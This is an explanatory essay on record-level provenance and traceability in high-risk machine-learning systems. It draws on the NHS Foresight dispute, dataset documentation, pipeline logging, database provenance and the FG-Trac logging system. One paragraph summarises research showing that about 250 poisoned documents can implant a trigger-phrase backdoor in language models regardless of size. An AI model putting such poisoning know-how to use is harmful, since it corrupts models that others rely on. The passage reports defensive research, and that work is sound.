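# Tracing individual data records through high-risk machine-learning systems: provenance, attribution and accountability

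## What does it mean to trace one record?

Machine learning produces a predictive program, called a model, by fitting it to examples. Each example is a record, or sample, such as one patient's scan with its diagnosis, or one loan application with a note of whether the borrower repaid. Tracing a record means reconstructing what happened to it, from its collection to the finished model's predictions. Provenance, or lineage, is the wider term for the whole history of where data came from and what people did to it. Most provenance work follows datasets and models, and following a single record through the same systems is much harder.

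Tracing individual records makes most sense for high-risk systems, meaning those whose mistakes can seriously damage someone's health, safety or rights. In this ordinary sense (EU law has its own list of categories), programs that look for tumours in scans, score borrowers, rank job applicants or pick out benefit claims for a fraud check are high-risk, while one that recommends films is not. In *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026) accept that many applications can do without record-level tracing, but argue that nobody can responsibly deploy a high-risk system without it. That is a strong claim, since they also say that existing systems show almost nothing about what happens to individual records.

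### The dispute over Foresight

In May 2025 the NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), a London research centre, announced a national pilot of Foresight, a model that predicts patients' future diagnoses and treatments from their past ones. Researchers at University College London and King's College London had trained it in the Secure Data Environment, a closed computing system belonging to NHS England, the body in charge of the health service. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the training data covered about 57 million people and over 10 billion events, such as admissions, diagnoses and medications, from November 2018 to December 2023.

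Some of that data came from family doctors (GPs), and NHS England had collected it for research on Covid-19. On 29 May the joint IT committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) emailed NHS England to recommend that it pause the project and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. *Foresight*, a talk by one of the model's developers (Ellershaw, 2025), summarises the email. NHS England paused the project. According to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*, the doctors' bodies had not known of this use. In a statement from the RCGP (2025), the college's chair wanted to be sure that nobody was using patients' data "beyond its scope, in this case to train an AI programme".

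On the approval of Foresight, a government answer in Parliament, reproduced on Parallel Parliament's *NHS* page on databases, described a board that dealt with pandemic research projects. Each project needed the consent of both the whole board and its NHS England representative. In July medConfidential, a group that campaigns on the privacy of medical records, gave the ICO a different account. Its *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025) points out that the minutes of NHS England's independent advisory group on data never mention the model, and that the public register of data uses held one line from 2020, three years before work on Foresight began. Both accounts can be true, since the board could approve a project that the advisory group had never seen.

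The project remains paused. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* reports that the ICO found that the data controller, the party that decides how and why to process personal data, was NHS England and not Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), the charity whose data centre had arranged the researchers' access. The investigation report seems not to be public, according to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026). When someone asked for the ICO's correspondence with NHS England about Foresight, the ICO withheld part of it, according to its *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025). A new legal Direction in 2026 authorised reuse of the pandemic GP data. In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint, a paper not yet peer reviewed. In the passage that medConfidential quotes, they say that before the pause they had trained several versions of the model and scored its predictions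 on a test set, but had not yet asked to export any results.

The researchers had announced that GP records went into the model, and nobody in the dispute denied it. But an individual patient would have struggled to find out whether her own were included. An objection registered with her GP kept her GP history out of the pandemic collection, but according to medConfidential's complaint, NHS England did not apply the separate National Data Opt-Out to pandemic projects. The register listed 49 linked datasets for the umbrella project that Foresight belonged to, while Ellershaw counts eight for Foresight itself. medConfidential believes the researchers also had access to a Covid-era ethnicity dataset that the preprint doesn't list. If they did, no outsider can tell whether the model was trained on it. medConfidential is hostile to the project, but its point depends only on how widely the data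 was open to researchers, which NHS England could check.

### From collection to prediction

Ruth, an invented patient, has asthma and spent a week in hospital in 2021. Developers call the steps between her data and a prediction a pipeline. *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2020) groups these steps into those that deal with data (collection, preparation and feature selection) and those that deal with the model (training, testing and inference).

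Ruth's GP codes and her hospital admission start out in separate datasets. NHS England replaces her name and NHS number with a pseudonym, which links the data into one history. "Her record" could therefore mean one row in one dataset or the whole linked history. For Foresight, the linked history is the natural unit to trace because the model processes each patient's events in order.

Developers then clean the data by removing duplicates, dropping entries with impossible dates and settling on common codes. These steps can change or remove a record like Ruth's without anyone making a decision about her. The remaining data must be converted into numbers. As Ellershaw describes, Foresight's developers converted each coded history into a sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of about 40,000 symbols for diagnoses, procedures and other events. The model predicts the next token from the earlier ones.

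The developers then split the records. They use the training set to adjust the model, the validation set to choose between versions of it, and the test set to measure the version they chose. *Learning Continuous Patient Trajectories from Electronic Health Records* (2026), for example, uses GP records of people with heart failure. Its developers took 815,092 patients from one database, held out a random 15% of them (about 122,000) for validation, and tested the model on all 53,599 patients from a second database. They held out whole patients rather than single visits, so that the model wasn't tested on a person's later visits after being fitted to the earlier ones. It is hard to say whether the validation patients' records were "used", because the developers didn't adjust the model on them but did rely on them to decide which version to keep.

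Suppose Ruth lands in the training set. The model at this point is a formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters; Foresight has 243 million. The training software takes a small group of records, a batch, and computes two things for each record. One is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's prediction is. The other is the gradient, the direction and size of the parameter change that would alter the loss fastest. The software then moves the parameters against the average gradient of the batch:

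$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{|B_t|}\sum_{i \in B_t} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta_t, z_i)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters after $t$ updates, $B_t$ for the batch, $z_i$ for a record in it, $\ell$ for the loss, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. (Practical systems use refinements of this rule, but the principle carries over.)

In a toy model with one parameter, suppose a batch of four records has gradients of 0.2, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.4. They average 0.1, so with a learning rate of 0.01 the parameter falls by 0.001. If the 0.4 comes from Ruth's record, removing it leaves three gradients that sum to zero, and the parameter doesn't move. Her record therefore accounts for this entire step. But it may not account for a change of 0.001 in the final value, because the next batch's gradients depend on the parameter's new value, and thousands of later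 steps may cancel or amplify the record's effect.

An epoch is one pass through the training set, and Ruth's record normally comes up once in each. At intervals the software saves a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint, so that someone can later return to the model as it stood partway through training. Prediction, or inference, is the use of the finished model on a case. In online learning, however, a model keeps updating as data arrives, so training, testing and inference overlap, as Toreini and colleagues note. This makes it harder to say when a record had its effect.

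The trained model has no entry for Ruth that someone could look up. Foresight has between four and five times as many parameters as there are people in its data, and the patients share those parameters. A model can memorise parts of some records, but it has no index of whose they were. Anyone who wants to trace Ruth's record needs logs made during training, or has to infer its history afterwards.

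### Five questions

Had Ruth written to NHS England in 2025 to ask what Foresight had done with her data, she could have meant any of these:

1. Was my record used?
2. When, and in what role?
3. How much did it affect a given prediction?
4. Can someone else verify the answer?
5. What follows from it?

Each version of the model either was or wasn't trained on a given record. A list of the pseudonyms in the training set would show which, if somebody kept one. Without the list, an outsider can try membership inference, a statistical test that looks for signs in the model's behaviour that a record was in the training data. The test requires access to the model. To protect the data, NHS England keeps both it and the trained model inside the secure environment, which is open only to approved researchers, so Ruth can't run the test herself.

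Establishing when Ruth's record was used, and in what role, requires a per-record trace, a log that follows her pseudonym through the split, the batches and the checkpoints. A list for the whole dataset cannot distinguish her from someone in the validation set. For this reason, FG-Trac, the logging system built by Chen and colleagues, logs each record's role when the data is split.

No log can show how much Ruth's record affected a prediction, because that depends on what the model would have predicted if it had been trained without her record. Researchers have to estimate the difference with an influence score, which is calculated for one training record and one prediction. Her record might matter to the forecast for another patient with the same rare complication and hardly affect anyone else's. People easily confuse use with influence. A developer may argue that one history among 57 million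 made no difference, which is probably true for nearly every prediction, but this doesn't answer someone who objected to the use of their record. Similarly, proof that a record was in the training set doesn't show that it caused a bad prediction.

Logs and scores both come from the organisation whose conduct is in doubt, so verifying them is a separate question. Chen and colleagues point out that a developer can delete, edit or regenerate a log after training. They propose a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint of the logs that the developer publishes early so that later changes can be detected. A commitment cannot establish that the log was true when the developer wrote it, so Ruth would also need somebody independent with permission to check.

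The consequences of the answer depend on rules, such as a promise to patients, a contract or a statute. The Foresight dispute was mostly about rules, specifically whether training a general predictor of illness counted as research on Covid-19. Ellershaw lists predicting the disease's direct and indirect effects among the project's aims and describes the data as available only for Covid-19 research. medConfidential replies that the original publicity barely mentioned Covid. A perfect log of all 57 million histories would not have settled that argument, though it would have resolved the doubts about opt-outs and the ethnicity data.

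### Whose question is it?

Traceability differs from explainability, and a system can have either without the other. Explainability, as Chen and colleagues use the word, concerns whether and how people can interpret a model's decisions, such as a bank's refusal of an applicant because her debts are large for her income. Traceability concerns whether people can reconstruct how a pipeline used its data. Foresight's developers compared their model with a logistic regression, an old and simple method in which each diagnosis carries one visible weight. A doctor could see from those weights why the model rates a patient as likely to fall ill, but not know whose histories set them. A developer could also keep flawless logs for a network that nobody can interpret. Influence scores have elements of both, since they explain a prediction by pointing to training records. Chen and colleagues regard them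 as after-the-fact explanations unless logs tie them to actual events in training.

The two kinds of question tend to come from different people, the data subject (the person a record is about) and the decision subject (the person a prediction is about). Ruth, as a data subject, wants to know what became of her own history. Someone who moved to England in 2024 has no history in Foresight's data, which stops in December 2023, but a doctor could still run the model on her. She would want to know what drove the prediction, and whether errors in other people's records had distorted it.

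Their interests can conflict. Showing the newcomer which training records mattered most to her prediction also reveals something about strangers. Pseudonyms give limited protection. medConfidential's complaint gives the example of a woman who has given birth three or more times, whose set of maternity dates is almost certainly unique and links to every other diagnosis in her history. NHS England's director of data access has conceded to reporters that with rich health data it is "very hard" to be certain nobody could be identified, according to ZME Science.

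### Who has to answer

Accountability is a relation in which one party has to answer for what happened and another can judge the answer and impose consequences. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, describe the task as apportioning responsibility for an occurrence and working out who owes an explanation for it. The explanation may be owed to a user, a regulator or a court, depending on the setting. The parties that answer are people and organisations, even when a machine made the decision. *Decision Provenance* holds that technology can supply evidence but will not "solve" accountability.

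Foresight supports them, because the project was held to account without any per-record trace. The doctors learned enough from a public announcement to object, they had the standing to do so, and NHS England had the power to stop the work. NHS England also closed the approval route that Foresight had used, according to medConfidential, and its advisory group reviewed the pending projects already approved by that route and declined to support most of them. The claim that high-risk systems need record-level tracing is therefore too broad. People can hold an organisation to account for a whole project without it, but not when the complaint is about one person, such as a patient who had opted out and suspects that her history was included anyway.

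A trace can also exist without anyone being required to answer for how the record was used. A complete log could sit in the secure environment for years without anyone in authority reading it, and it would not settle who owes the explanation. The ICO's reported finding depended on which organisation had made the decisions about access. medConfidential disputes that finding, citing a line in the preprint that directs people who want the data to an HDR UK email address. A log entry showing that Ruth's history went into a certain batch on a certain night would not help settle that dispute.

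## What do dataset documents and pipeline logs leave out?

The established ways of documenting a machine-learning system describe whole datasets, training runs or models. People write documents such as datasheets and model cards. During a run, software writes aggregate logs, which have no entry for each record. Policy proposals can have the same scope. Data Foundation's *Data Provenance in AI* (2025), which calls for provenance requirements for US federal AI systems, defines provenance as documentation of a dataset's origin, transformation, ownership, access and use.

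### Documents that people write

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like the sheets that list an electronic component's operating characteristics and test results. Creators answer questions about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, what it is suitable for, and who maintains it. Several questions come close to what Ruth wants to know. Creators should describe any recommended split into training and test data, any errors or redundancies, any way for people to revoke consent, and any plans to delete entries later. But each answer covers the dataset as a whole. If a creator writes that patients can opt out through their GP, that fully answers the question about consent, yet Ruth still can't tell whether her own opt-out took effect.

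Gebru and colleagues write that datasheets are not meant for data provenance or version tracking, or as proof of what a dataset contains. They also oppose automating the process of writing them, because its main purpose is to make creators think about their choices. It would therefore be unfair to fault a datasheet for lacking the history of each record, but an organisation would also be wrong to offer one as evidence of what it did with a particular person's data.

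Google's data cards are shorter and more structured. In *Data Cards*, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) describe making 22 of them with 12 teams and developing a template of 31 themes, including filtering, labelling, retention and differences between versions. The template's questions have three levels of detail. The most detailed questions, called microscopes, cover the human decisions and assumptions behind the data, not individual records. A card can include a few typical and unusual examples only as illustrations. Cards are also written for readers who have access to technical help. Pushkarna and colleagues recommend a different kind of explanation for people who use a product and may supply data through it.

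Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the equivalent for models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), partly so that people could compare models before using them. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), a model card has sections on intended use, the factors that affect performance (such as demographic group), the metrics, the training and evaluation data, and the results for each group. A pneumonia detector's card could show that the detector misses more cases in women than in men, but it would describe the training data in general terms.

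Many of these documents are incomplete even as descriptions of whole datasets. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that the documentation of public datasets was most complete on uses and least complete on collection and processing, the stages where developers are most likely to drop, alter or relabel a record. Pushkarna and colleagues saw teams copy a finished data card from a similar dataset and leave its answers in place, which spread errors from card to card. Teams also wrote "N/A" when they were unsure. Both practices make a completed field weak evidence that anyone checked the answer.

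### Logs that software writes

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, has a general vocabulary for provenance called PROV. *PROV DM* describes a history in terms of entities (such as datasets and models), activities (processes that use or create entities) and agents (those who bear responsibility). Foresight's training would be an activity that used a set of patient histories and generated a model, with the researchers as agents. PROV also has derivations, which link an entity to the one it came from. An entity can be a single record as well as a whole dataset, so Ruth's history could be one, but somebody would have to choose to create 57 million entities instead of one.

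Developers more often use an experiment tracker, a program that notes what went into each training run and what came out. For a dataset, the widely used tracker MLflow stores a name, a source, a schema (the columns and their types), a profile (summary statistics) and a digest, which is a short fingerprint computed from the data. An example in its documentation concerns white wines. Slightly rearranged, the log looks like this:

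```
name:     wine-quality-white
digest:   2a1e42c4
profile:  4898 rows, 58776 elements
schema:   fixed acidity (double) ... quality (long)
source:   winequality-white.csv
context:  training
```

The number of elements is 4,898 wines times twelve columns. Anyone with the file can recompute the digest to check that it is the same file, but the log has no entry for individual wines. Developers can log the training, validation and test sets separately to record the size of each, and can add counts of duplicates and missing values.

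The digest can also miss changes to a dataset. MLflow computes it from the contents of an ordinary dataset, but uses only the name, source and schema for a metadata-only dataset and a sample of rows for large evaluation sets. Someone could change a row outside that sample without changing the digest. Developers also almost always modify data before use, and Databricks' *Log Inputs*, a reference page for the logging interface, warns that the logged source may not reproduce the dataset if they do.

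Other systems store more. *Tribuo* (Pocock, 2021) presents an Oracle library that keeps the provenance inside the model, so that nobody can lose it or attach it to the wrong model. This provenance includes the number of training examples, the transformations, a hash (another fingerprint) of the data, the settings of the training algorithm, and the seeds (starting values) of the random number generators. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) describes yProv4ML, which writes logs in PROV format. Its example is a set of training runs on the Frontier supercomputer, with models of 100 million to 1.4 billion parameters and about 800,000 patches of satellite imagery.

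Padovani and colleagues call their logs fine-grained, which is true for time and hardware. A developer can follow the loss, power consumption and processor use through a run, but can't look up what happened to one patch. Size may be part of the reason. One log in their storage tests took up about 40 megabytes, and a 50-byte line for each of the 800,000 patches would add another 40 megabytes every epoch. A supercomputing centre could easily store that, but it has little reason to unless it expects someone to ask about a single patch.

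### Two runs with the same log

Suppose a chest X-ray taken during Ruth's week in hospital showed pneumonia, and so did a chest X-ray of Omar, another invented patient. The hospital trains a pneumonia detector on a file of 1,000 X-rays from different patients, 300 labelled "pneumonia" and 700 labelled "clear". The developers log the file and its digest, then run a script to prepare the data. A quality filter drops one X-ray. A faulty merge then duplicates another X-ray and labels both copies "clear".

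In run A, the filter drops Ruth's X-ray and the faulty merge affects Omar's. In run B it is the other way round.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| **In the log** | | |
| X-rays in the original file | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Digest of the original file | same | same |
| Dropped by the filter | 1 | 1 |
| Duplicates in the training set | 1 | 1 |
| Training labels, pneumonia / clear | 298 / 702 | 298 / 702 |
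| **Not in the log** | | |
| Uses of Ruth's X-ray in ten epochs | 0 | 20 |
| Uses of Omar's X-ray in ten epochs | 20 | 0 |

In run A, Ruth's X-ray is not used in training. In run B, the software uses it twenty times, and each time its gradient pushes the model towards labelling her pneumonia "clear". The final losses would probably differ slightly, but they often do between repeated runs on parallel hardware. If the developers had computed the digest from the prepared data, the two digests would also differ, which would show that the training sets were not the same, but not which patients were affected or how. A real investigator usually has the log of only one run and nothing to compare it to.

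The log doesn't connect its counts to individual patients. It records that the filter dropped an X-ray but not whose, so either patient could be the one whose data the hospital never used. It gives 1,000 training rows and the number of epochs, but neither figure reveals that the rows come from only 999 patients, or that one patient's X-ray was used twice in each epoch. If a radiologist found the labeling mistake a year later, the label totals would not help her work out which models were trained on the wrong label. She would need to know which version of the label was used for each checkpoint.

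The documents and logs also leave out whether each record was used for training or testing, and duplicates make this omission worse. Suppose the merge happens before the developers randomly split the data into 80% for training and 20% for testing. The chance that one copy goes into training and the other into testing is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 32%. The test set would then include an X-ray the model had already been trained on, with the same wrong label, and if the model repeated the mistake, its answer would be scored as correct.

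Totals also can't show whether the hospital acted on a withdrawal of consent. If Ruth withdraws and a new patient joins before the next training run, the file still has 1,000 X-rays. A datasheet may accurately describe how patients can withdraw, but if the faulty merge gave the second copy of Ruth's X-ray a new identifier, a script that deletes by identifier will miss that copy.

Anyone with the original file, the exact code and the random seeds could recover the missing history by rerunning the preparation and watching where Ruth's X-ray went. For a small pipeline that behaves identically each time, this may be the simplest way to trace a record. It was not yet automatic in the more elaborate systems. Pocock listed full reproduction of a run as future work, as did Padovani and colleagues. Rerunning also depends on keeping the original data. If the hospital deletes Ruth's X-ray because she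 withdrew consent, the file no longer matches its digest, and a random split of the remaining 999 may put other patients in different sets. The hospital could then no longer use a rerun to find out what had happened to her data. With a per-record trace, it would not need to rerun anything.

### Evidence that single records matter

Mistakes like the faulty merge do happen in medical research. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19* (Roberts et al., 2021) reviewed models that diagnosed the disease or predicted its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. The search found 2,212 papers and preprints from 1 January to 3 October 2020, of which 415 remained after an initial screening and 62 after a check of how well each study had reported its methods. None of the models in those 62 was fit for clinical use, because of flaws in method,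 biases in the data, or both.

One recurrent problem was so-called Frankenstein datasets, which combine other public datasets under a new name. A team could train a model on one of these and test it on another without realising that the two shared images. An accurate row count and digest for each dataset would not reveal the overlap.

With a full list of each dataset's sources, which is dataset-level provenance, these teams would have seen the risk of overlap. To find and remove the shared images, however, they would have needed an identifier for each image that stayed the same when datasets were repackaged. Overlap was one of many flaws the review found, so we can't tell from it how much the duplicates inflated any model's accuracy.

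In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents designed to make the models produce nonsense whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 of these documents were enough to implant the behaviour at every model size, although the largest model had trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. The documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

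No ordinary summary of a dataset would show a share that small. The result contradicts the natural assumption that a few bad records matter less as the dataset grows, which would have made totals and averages a reasonable guide to risk. As a case for tracing, though, the result is limited. The behaviour was simple and the documents were made to work together, so it doesn't follow that one ordinary patient's record has a comparable effect. A per-record trace also would not have identified the documents as malicious, but once someone had found them, it could have shown where they came from and which checkpoints were trained on them.

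### What summaries do better

The COVID-19 review also gives a good reason to use datasheets. Many of the models used healthy or pneumonia images from a dataset of children aged one to five, while their COVID-19 patients were adults. A model could score well by telling children from adults. One line about age in the documentation would reveal this, but a perfect history of each X-ray might not unless someone compiled the patients' ages.

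Dataset documentation can raise questions about representativeness. Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025), in *TechOps*, offer documentation templates designed around the EU's AI Act and test one on an online retailer's dataset of customers' skin tones. A reader can see that most of the customers have light skin, and that a system built on their photos might work less well for other people. In a Google dataset that Pushkarna and colleagues discuss, the data card showed that nearly 40% of the labels for perceived age were "unknown". Reviewers couldn't tell whether that was acceptable, and their questions led to a discussion of how the labellers had used the category.

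Summaries can also include the reasons for decisions. A trace may show that a script filled a gap in Ruth's record with the most common value, but not why the team chose this over deleting the row. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends putting such decisions in the datasheet, so that the next user doesn't have to work them out from a lineage graph. If a datasheet with honest answers about notice and consent had been published for Foresight, most of the doctors' objections would have come up before training began.

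Privacy is another reason to record summaries rather than lists of individuals. A list of everyone whose record went into an HIV model is a list of people with a connection to HIV, even if it uses pseudonyms. Summaries expose much less, though a figure for a very small group can still identify someone. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* suggests that future test sets could use differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise so that published results reveal little about any one person. Summaries also take less work. Gebru and colleagues concede that a datasheet will always take time to write, but an organisation writes only one per dataset, and a basic tracker needs only a few lines of code.

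### Governing data by category

The most developed version of this approach borrows from finance. Yalta and Yalta (2026), in *Smart Data Portfolios*, treat the kinds of data that a company trains on, such as billing records or location traces, like assets in an investment portfolio. Each category $i$ has a weight $w_i$, its share of the training mixture, and the weights add up to one. A regulator decides which categories are allowed, sets upper or lower limits on some of their weights, and caps the total risk. The company then looks for the mixture that gives the best model:

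$$\max_w M(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha F(w) + \beta P(w) + \gamma R(w) \le \bar{\sigma}$$

$M(w)$ is the measured performance of a model trained on the mixture $w$. The risk has three parts: $F$ for differences in performance between groups of people, $P$ for defects in provenance and quality (such as missing evidence of consent), and $R$ for instability when conditions change. The regulator chooses $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to reflect its priorities, and $\bar{\sigma}$ is the cap.

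One of their invented examples is a telephone company that decides which customers can buy a handset on credit. The last column is the sum of each category's scores for $F$, $P$ and $R$.

| Category | Weight | Raw risk |
|---|---|---|
| Payment and billing history | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Tariff choices | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Device attributes | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Coarse usage patterns | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Behavioural traces | 0.05 | 0.21 |

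With $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ all equal to one third, the risk of the portfolio is a third of the weighted sum of the last column. That sum is 0.07, so the risk is about 0.023. Yalta and Yalta give 0.081, which doesn't match their own table. They compare it with a cap of 0.10, but on these figures even a model trained only on behavioural traces would score 0.07, so no mixture could exceed the cap. They also describe a separate 10% limit on behavioural traces as binding, although the mixture contains only 5%. The numbers are only illustrative, and the errors don't invalidate the idea. One merit of the format is that any reader can find such errors by redoing the sum, without seeing any customer's data.

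A customer refused credit would receive a report explaining the decision in terms of the approved mixture. Yalta and Yalta argue that people in this position want to know which data the model used and with what priority, and seldom ask about its internal workings. For someone who objects to behavioural tracking in credit decisions, the mixture's weights are a useful answer, more so than millions of log entries would be.

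These percentages are little help to a customer who suspects that the company trained its model on a false record of her as a defaulter. Payment and billing history makes up 40% of the mixture whether her record is right or wrong. If the company measures that share by counting records, as the framework allows, a duplicate of her record would count towards the 40%.

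## How can a system log what happened to each record?

Database researchers worked on this problem well before machine learning made it pressing. A query combines rows from several tables into a new table, and anyone who doubts a row in the new table needs to find the rows it came from. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) reviews three ways to describe this connection: why-, how- and where-provenance.

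Suppose a hospital has a table of patients and a table of medical histories. A clerk has entered Ruth twice in the patient table, as rows $p_1$ and $p_2$, and her history is row $h_1$. A script joins the tables by patient number and removes duplicates, which leaves one row for Ruth.

Why-provenance lists the witnesses for that row. A witness is a set of input rows that is enough by itself to put the row in the result. Ruth's row has two witnesses, $\{p_1, h_1\}$ and $\{p_2, h_1\}$. How-provenance gives the derivation as a formula, $p_1 h_1 + p_2 h_1$, in which multiplication means that the query used the rows together and addition means that either combination is enough. The formula also counts repeated use, which a list of witnesses doesn't show. In an example about travel agencies, Cheney and colleagues give one row the formula $t_1^2 + t_1 t_3$, which means that one way of deriving it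 uses row $t_1$ twice. Where-provenance traces single cells to the cells they were copied from, so the county in Ruth's final row traces to the county cells of $p_1$ and $p_2$.

If Ruth withdraws her consent, the hospital can tell from the two witnesses that deleting only $p_1$ is not enough. It could not tell this from a plain list of the three rows involved.

Recording more detail takes more computing. ProvSQL's *Where-Provenance*, a manual page for a tool that adds provenance to the PostgreSQL database, explains that the feature is off by default because it slows every query. Provenance also depends on how the programmer wrote the query, so a developer who tidies up a script can change the trace without changing the result. For example, if both hospital tables have a surname column, the where-provenance of Ruth's surname depends on which column the programmer selected.

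### Following a row through filters, joins and averages

Data preparation for machine learning uses many of the same operations. In *Lightweight Inspection of Data Preprocessing in Native Machine Learning Pipelines*, Grafberger, Stoyanovich and Schelter describe a script that prepares data for predicting which patients will have serious complications. It joins patients to their histories and calculates the average number of complications in each age group. It labels a patient "high risk" if she had more than 1.2 times the average for her age group, and then keeps only patients from certain counties.

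Here are three invented patients in one age group, with Ruth's duplicate now gone:

| Identifier after the join | Patient | Complications | County | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p_1 h_1$ | Ruth | 4 | kept | not high risk |
| $p_3 h_3$ | Omar | 2 | kept | not high risk |
| $p_4 h_4$ | Lena | 6 | dropped | high risk |

The average is 4, so the threshold is 4.8 and Ruth falls below it. Lena's row never reaches the model because of her county, but it was counted in the average. Without it, the average would have been 3 and the threshold 3.6, and Ruth would have been labelled "high risk". A trace that follows only the surviving rows would list Lena's data as unused, although it changed Ruth's label. The tracing software therefore has to attach all three identifiers, or possibly thousands in a real age group, to the average and pass them on to every row that the average helps to label.

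Grafberger and his co-authors built mlinspect, a library that can track rows through such scripts. It works on Python code that uses pandas and scikit-learn, two popular data-science libraries, and developers don't have to add logging commands. As the script runs, mlinspect intercepts its calls to these libraries and builds a graph of the operations. It adds a hidden column of row identifiers, keeps the column through filters, joins and splits, and removes it before returning the data to the script's own code. After a join, each new row has the identifiers of both its source rows.

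mlinspect traces individuals mainly to catch steps that distort the mix of people in the data. The example script drops the age-group column early on, but mlinspect keeps each patient's age group as an annotation, so it can still check whether the county filter removed too many older patients. In tests on 1,000 to 1,000,000 rows, the extra running time grew in proportion to the number of rows for nearly every operation.

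To save time, however, mlinspect keeps only one possible source when a script removes duplicates. For Ruth it would keep either $p_1$ or $p_2$, but the hospital needs both when she withdraws. The same shortcut applied to an average would leave out Lena as a source. The prototype also did not support custom functions, loops or branches. This may matter little for typical notebooks, since Grafberger and colleagues cite a study of several million notebooks in which over 80% of the code cells had little or no branching or looping. A hospital's production code could well be more complicated.

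### Why lineage is not enough once training starts

*Instrumentation and Analysis of Native ML Pipelines via Logical Query Plans* (Grafberger, 2024), a later overview, treats model training as a "black-box aggregation", a single operation that takes in all the rows and produces a model. Extending lineage into the training loop would give useless answers, because each record in a batch contributes to the change in nearly every parameter, and every later update builds on that change. By the end of the first epoch, the lineage of almost any parameter, and of any prediction, is the whole training set. Someone who asked which patient histories contributed to one of Foresight's forecasts would get the pseudonym of every patient in its training set.

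Lineage can become this broad even before training. Developers often rescale a column such as income by subtracting the average and dividing by a measure of spread, so each patient's rescaled income depends on everyone else's income.

For an ordinary neural network, every training record counts as "used", but other designs allow a more specific log. A nearest-neighbour model predicts from the few stored records most similar to the new case, so its lineage stays short. Developers can also split the data into portions, train a separate model on each, and combine the predictions, which confines each record to one of the models.

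A usage log can still distinguish records by role, time, batch and number of uses. The hospital in the pneumonia example could have used one to tell run A from run B and to see which label applied at each use.

### The five logs in FG-Trac

FG-Trac, which Chen and colleagues introduced in January 2026, attaches to an existing training program and writes five logs:

| Log | When FG-Trac writes it | Contents |
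|---|---|---|
| User mapping | when data arrives | a pseudonym for each person |
| Training role | when developers split the data | training, validation or test |
| Modality attention (optional) | during training | the weight the model gave to each type of data, such as scans or clinical text |
| Sample contribution score | at selected checkpoints | influence scores for pairs of records |
| Training action | throughout | times, computing costs, model versions and key events |

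An auditor with permission could look up Ruth's pseudonym in all five logs and assemble her record's history. The auditor would learn from the role log that her record was in the training set, and from the action log which run and version of the model used the batches containing it.

Someone with access to the log may be able to recover the identifier behind a pseudonym. FG-Trac makes the pseudonym by applying SHA-256, a public scrambling function, to the person's identifier. If a hospital used NHS numbers as identifiers, there would be at most a billion possible inputs, because the last of the ten digits is only a check on the others. An ordinary computer could scramble all of them in minutes and match the results to the log. Mixing a secret key into the calculation would prevent this.

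FG-Trac would also miss processing done before training, because its published procedure records preprocessing batch by batch, inside the training loop. It would record the cropping of an image as the program loads it, but not a quality filter that ran on the whole file beforehand. If that filter dropped an X-ray, the log would contain no training events for it and no reason for its absence. To explain the absence, the developers would need row tracking like mlinspect's in the earlier steps, and the same identifiers in both systems.

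### Does logging change the model?

Chen and colleagues first tested FG-Trac on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny photographs of animals and vehicles. They trained a small image classifier for 100 epochs with and without logging. It labelled 76.4% of test images correctly without logging and 76.2% with it. An epoch took 9.31 seconds without logging and 9.47 with it, a difference smaller than the usual variation between epochs. The logs, or ledger, took up about 1.2 GB, and the researchers could use them to retrieve a history for each of the 60,000 images.

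The next experiments used a model that combines brain scans with facts such as age and sex. The ABIDE dataset concerns autism and has 871 people, while ADHD-200 concerns attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and has 582. Overall accuracy hardly changed with logging (82.0% in both cases on ABIDE, 82.4% and 82.7% on ADHD-200). Epochs took 2.48 times as long on ABIDE and 2.93 times as long on ADHD-200, and the ledgers reached about 1.07 GB and 0.48 GB respectively.

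On ADHD-200, sensitivity (the share of people with the condition whom the model detects) rose from 89.6% to 91.8% with logging. That 2.2-point rise is larger than either standard deviation (1.0 and 0.7 points), although the paper reports that the differences in sensitivity and specificity were within one standard deviation. Specificity (the share of people without the condition whom the model clears) fell by 1.1 points. Logging probably didn't make the model better at finding the disorder. The extra code may have used some random numbers and so changed later steps, or the graphics processors (GPUs) may have rounded differently. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) describes the second effect. Its experiments fixed the seed of every random number generator, but several common operations could still give slightly different gradients from one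 run to the next because the GPU software was not in its deterministic mode. Chen and colleagues could test whether logging affects training by running it with and without FG-Trac in that mode and comparing the parameters, which should match exactly.

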